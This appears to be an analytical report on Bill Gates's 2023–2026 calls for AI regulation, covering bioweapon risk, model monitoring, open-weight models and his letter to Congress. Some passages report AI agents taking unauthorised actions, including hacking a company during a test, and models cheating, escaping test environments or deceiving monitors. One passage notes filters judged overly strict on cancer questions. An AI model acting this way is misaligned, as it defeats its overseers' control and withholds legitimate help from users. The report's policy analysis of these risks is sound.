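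Gates had become more definite about who should make the rules, and he wanted them to be binding. In July 2023 he had urged companies to act responsibly. Now he said that you can't expect them to walk away from a market opportunity "unless the government decides what the rules are". He said companies should help educate the government, but only government looks after society as a whole. He expected lawmakers to begin with concrete matters such as copyright, deepfakes and liability for unreliable AI in medicine or hiring. He was fine with that, but he still thought the biggest issue was how society would adjust to the gain in productivity, which he ranked above the danger from powerful models.

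### The January 2026 letter

Gates mentioned bioterrorism only in passing in his July 2023 essay, but gave it much more weight in the annual letter he published on 9 January 2026. *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he recalled his 2015 talk warning that the world was not ready for a pandemic, and wrote that good preparation would have greatly reduced the suffering from Covid. He wrote that a non-government group using "open source AI tools" to design a biological weapon was now an even greater risk than a natural pandemic. GeekWire called this his top concern about AI.

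Gates wanted the world to manage two problems better, misuse of AI by bad actors and disruption to jobs. He did not include loss of control. He thought AI had already made software developers at least twice as efficient, and suggested using 2026 to prepare for wider changes, perhaps by shortening the working week or keeping AI out of some areas. He wanted society to be "deliberate" about how it develops and governs AI, and expected governments as well as markets to lead its introduction. Neither Pringle nor GeekWire reports any specific rule that he wanted for open-weight models.

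Gates's ranking of bioterrorism above natural pandemics is a judgement, because researchers can estimate how often natural pandemics occur, but nobody has yet caused one with a weapon designed by AI. A group would also need laboratory skill and materials to make and spread such a weapon. But a designer could choose a pathogen for how fast it spreads and how many people it kills, so even a small probability of an attack could justify the ranking. Early detection and quick vaccine development would help against any new disease, whether natural or engineered, so governments can act on his advice without accepting his ranking.

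The warning undermines the answer he had given Altman two years earlier, that good guys with equally powerful systems would keep the bad guys in check. That can work in cyber defence, as he had argued in July 2023. In a pandemic, a defender with a good model might design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of people while the disease spreads.

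Altman's inspectors might not help much either, because they would visit only the few largest clusters. A group planning an attack could download an open-weight model trained on a smaller cluster.

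## Gates's call for binding AI rules, August to December 2026

On 26 August 2026 Gates published *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, an essay of nearly 6,000 words. In it he went well beyond his January letter, calling for compulsory monitoring of some models, new national and international institutions, and taxes on AI and robots. By December he had a list of requests for Congress.

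### Why Gates spoke out

Gates told The New York Times, in an interview reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that technology had stunned him three times. The first two were the graphical interface he saw in 1980 and OpenAI's demonstration in 2022. The third was Claude Code, a programming tool made by Anthropic, which he studied in 2026 and found "in a meaningful sense better than I am". Gates could judge this himself because coding is the subject he knows best, whereas in 2022 he had needed an outside expert to mark the biology exam.

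He also thought the industry was ignoring its own warnings. He told GeekWire that people in AI had for years named points at which they would stop and think hard: when AI made bioweapons easier to build, made cyberattacks easier to launch, led people to depend on machines emotionally, wiped out large numbers of jobs, or escaped human control. He said the industry was now passing all of these points, and that no company wanted to be the first to slow down.

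In September Gates told the podcaster Ezra Klein that AI had crossed the cyber and biological thresholds early that year. According to *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026), his reasons were that models were finding security bugs in code that humans had checked for more than 20 years, and that small groups could now design a new pathogen, which only states could do before. The cyber claim is easier to check, because others can confirm whether a bug exists. Gates gave less evidence for his claim that AI can already help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions of people, which also depends on whether a group could make and spread the pathogen it designed.

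Gates said that people who understand AI are "very worried" in private but keep quiet because they are raising money. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* reports that he named many of the industry's leaders among the worried. Gates is the only source for this, since he was describing private conversations, but public statements support his claim that they are worried. The heads of several AI companies had already pressed Congress for safeguards against bioweapons in June, as Fortune (2026) reported. By late September the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had all called for slower development, according to Reuters' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026). If they were voicing their concern openly, his complaint that executives hide it was soon out of date.

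Some people doubt Gates as a messenger because of his wealth, Microsoft's antitrust record and his dealings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which returned to the news when Epstein's emails were released early in 2026. Gates replied that he knows the industry from the inside and no longer has to pursue a company's profits. On Epstein, he said he had answered all of a House committee's questions in June and that he learns from his mistakes. GeekWire notes that nobody has accused him of wrongdoing. These doubts matter more for his account of private conversations, which outsiders can't check, than for his proposals, which anyone can assess.

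Gates defended Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whose warnings had put him at odds with the White House, the Pentagon and much of the industry. Gates said people were attacking "the person who's the most open about the downsides." But he also criticized Anthropic, telling Klein that the filters on its Mythos and Fable models were too strict, so that people asking about cancer ended up with a smaller model.

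### Compulsory monitoring and the voluntary alternative

Gates's most specific proposal in August concerned models that can design new molecules, which could let someone engineer a disease. He wanted compulsory monitoring of all such models, including free ones. The rule would also have to stop a company from copying a model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. He told the Times he would happily debate anyone who opposed mandatory reviews of such systems.

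A company that runs a model on its own servers could comply fairly easily, because it handles every request and can keep records. An open-weight model is much harder to monitor, since anyone who downloads it can run it on a private computer. Gates suggested to Klein that open models could stay free and customisable but be required to run on platforms where governments can check that the safeguards remain. In a podcast interview that October, he said regulators should concentrate on the platforms that host and distribute software, according to Huxiu's *比尔·盖茨最新访谈* (2026).

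This would keep open models cheap and adaptable, but people could no longer run them wherever they liked, which is much of what makes a model open-weight. It also wouldn't reach copies that people had already downloaded or platforms in countries that refused to take part.

Klein asked Gates about the view, which Klein attributed to President Trump and his adviser David Sacks, that product liability and companies' own interests will keep AI safe. Gates called relying on self-regulation "insane" and pointed out that drugs, aircraft and cars all face safety rules as well as lawsuits. In October he added that liability law doesn't work when nobody can identify the attacker. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, and no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

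The federal government had chosen voluntary testing under Trump's order of June 2026. Gates asked what threshold the testers were looking for and what would happen when a model crossed it. "The whole thing seems so empty to me," he told GeekWire. He also told CNN that the criteria for reviewing models and the actions to follow were "completely missing" (quoted in Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development*).

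The administration has since become stricter in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes its current approach as amounting to approval before release. It also reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of frontier models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Gates's criticism therefore fits the June order better than December's policy. He still has a case for legislation, because a president can abandon an informal approval system at any time.

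### A global body and a global slowdown

Gates wanted an international organisation as well as national ones, because countries with good rules of their own "will still be exposed to risks that cross borders", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body*. His models were nuclear weapons inspections, which look for violations; aviation rules, which set common safety standards; and the ozone-layer treaties, which phase out dangerous products. None of the reports on the essay explains which of these powers he would give the new body. In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged version of the essay, Gates asks the countries that host the leading developers and control the supply chain to begin meeting now.

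Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, replied in GeekWire that Gates had the diagnosis right "but the prescription mostly wrong". He pointed out that the new institutions would take years to build, although Gates also says the world can't afford to move slowly. Etzioni preferred using existing American agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration for AI in diagnosis and the Federal Trade Commission for AI-enabled fraud. He is also the expert in the ABC News report *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription* (Hutchinson, 2026), so both articles give the same critic's objections.

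Gates had accepted that the framework would take years, and gave that as a reason to start immediately. Etzioni is right that existing agencies can act in the meantime, but his examples are all ordinary uses of AI in fields that an agency already regulates. Regulating those uses wouldn't stop a terrorist from designing a pathogen with a downloaded model, which is the case that worries Gates most.

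Gates also wrote that he would "likely support" a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, but that he expected economic and geopolitical pressure to prevent one. That was his only stated objection, whereas in 2023 he had also argued that a pause would sacrifice large benefits.

*'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that by the end of September OpenAI had paused training for the second time in under three months, and Anthropic had temporarily halted training of some unreleased models. Both did so after their AI had taken actions nobody authorised. These pauses weaken Gates's claim that nobody will slow down first, but stopping for a few weeks doesn't show that a company could sustain a longer pause while its rivals continue. In October Gates still saw no slowdown plan that anyone could verify, and thought compulsory review by national governments was the realistic alternative.

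### Misuse and loss of control

Gates seemed to contradict himself about loss of control over AI. In August he told GeekWire that "we're seeing lack of control". A month later he told NBC that there was no current risk of AI getting "completely out of control", and that the urgent problem was bad people using it (Tilo, *Bill Gates calls for government safeguards on AI development*, 2026). In October he said the danger of AI getting out of control was years away, according to AFP's *Bill Gates warns cyberattacks most imminent AI threat* (2026).

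The statements are mostly consistent if "lack of control" means that AI systems sometimes do things their designers didn't intend. Gates wrote in his August essay that they already do, and OpenAI had disclosed in July that an autonomous agent hacked another company during a security test. Complete loss of control would mean that people couldn't stop such a system, and Gates told NBC that AI can't yet seize computers and resist attempts to shut it down. But his sense of the timing wavered, and he sounded more alarmed in August than in October.

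He told NBC that the two dangers need the same remedy, because monitoring that catches bad people would also show "if the AI itself is initiating harmful activity". This is partly right, since a record of an attack is useful whether a person or a model started it. But OpenAI's agent went wrong in a test, where monitoring customers would not have caught it. An AI system might also deceive its monitors. Gates said in October that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards high scores, exploit any gap their designers left in the rules, and may cheat or try to leave their test environment.

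Gates also doubts that a kill switch would solve either problem. In September he said that a kill switch alone wouldn't prevent misuse, because the authorities need records of what people are doing. At an Axios summit on 3 December he argued that society will come to rely on AI to protect power grids and banks, so switching it off could cut power to hospitals or disable the country's cyber defences. *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality* (Bragg, 2026) reports that he expects a significant attack in the news every week for several years, and hopes such incidents will make the US "wake up".

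### The letter to Congress

Gates published his open letter the next day, 4 December. He addressed it to the members of the 120th Congress, which begins in January 2027, and asked them to take seven steps in their first 100 days. Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*, lists them in his order:

1. Use AI in congressional offices.
2. Fund trials of AI in public services, and keep human help available.
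3. Create one office in the executive branch to direct AI policy across agencies.
4. Prepare for job losses with better tracking, retraining and tax rules that favour employment.
5. Require developers of the most advanced models to share safety evaluations and report incidents.
6. Set federal standards for AI companions used by minors.
7. Strengthen cyber and biological defences, and build an early-warning system.

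Gates wants Congress to reserve some work for humans, including teaching. For children, he wants age checks and a ban on AI companions designed to replace human relationships. In August, Etzioni objected to Gates's proposed tax on tokens, the units in which AI companies bill. He said it would fall harder on a class using an AI tutor than on a model that quietly replaces a call centre, though he supported the tax on robots.

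The fifth step contains most of what Gates wants on model safety. Developers would have to show the government their evaluations of biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks before releasing a model, according to Times of Oman's *'The stakes could not be higher'* (2026). Gates would also ban the release of sufficiently powerful models in forms that let people remove the safeguards, and would give federal regulators the power to enforce restrictions, according to Fried's *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (2026). Developers would also report incidents in a standard way, according to The News International's *Bill Gates sets out seven priorities for AI policy in US* (2026).

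Because users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, this rule would in practice ban their release above some level of capability. Gates had reportedly raised the security risks of such models at the 2023 forum. The rule he now proposed would bind only developers and platforms within reach of American law, which may be one reason he also asked for cooperation with China on cyber and biological risks, with progress by the time Trump hosts the G7 summit in 2027.

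The biggest gap is the lack of a defined threshold, an omission Gates had criticised in Trump's order. Reports of the letter refer to "advanced", "sufficiently powerful" or "high-capability" models, but none gives a number or test that developers could use to determine whether their models qualify. A limit on computing power would be easy to apply, but officials would have to keep lowering it, as with the one in Altman's inspection plan. A limit based on dangerous abilities would address the harm more directly, but officials would have to agree on the tests and keep them up to date.

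It is also unclear from the reports who would do the testing and which results would stop a release. A duty to "share" evaluations suggests that companies would test their own models, but Marsano (2026), in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*, summarises the step as safety testing with government oversight.

Incident reporting also needs definitions. Commenting on another proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. It also warns that mandatory evaluation is only as strong as the agency doing it. Under that framework, a developer could release its model if the government's testers missed their deadline.

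### The bills and the companies' proposals

Three proposals already before Congress were more precise than Gates's call on some points. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
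| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before every release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

In his letter, as reported, Gates asks for less than the MONITOR Act would require, because under his proposal developers would have to share their evaluations but would not need approval for every release. The SAFE AI Act is the closest of the three to his wish for a slower pace. Its evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally, whereas Gates's disclosures would come only before release, too late to prevent an accident like OpenAI's. The act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability works better for such actions than in the cases Gates described, because the responsible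 company is easier to identify than an anonymous attacker.

The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. It was still a discussion draft in December, and was the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer. The new Congress will have to start again on all three, because bills lapse when a Congress ends. None of the reports on the letter mentions Gates endorsing any of them.

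Gates endorsed two essays by AI company leaders, one by Amodei and one by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Fried doesn't identify which of Amodei's essays Gates meant. In June Amodei had published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which argued that political institutions were moving far too slowly for AI, and he told ABC News that month that the government should have a narrow power to block unsafe models. In September he called for "pacing the frontier". In his letter, Gates agreed with both ideas, asking for enforcement powers and writing that managing AI would be "a lot easier if the technology were advancing at a slower pace".

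Hashim and colleagues report that Altman and Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Gates rejects self-regulation, so such standards would satisfy him only if a government enforced them. Government enforcement might also suit the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell access to models that they run themselves, so a ban on removable safeguards would hurt them less than it would hurt competitors that release open weights.
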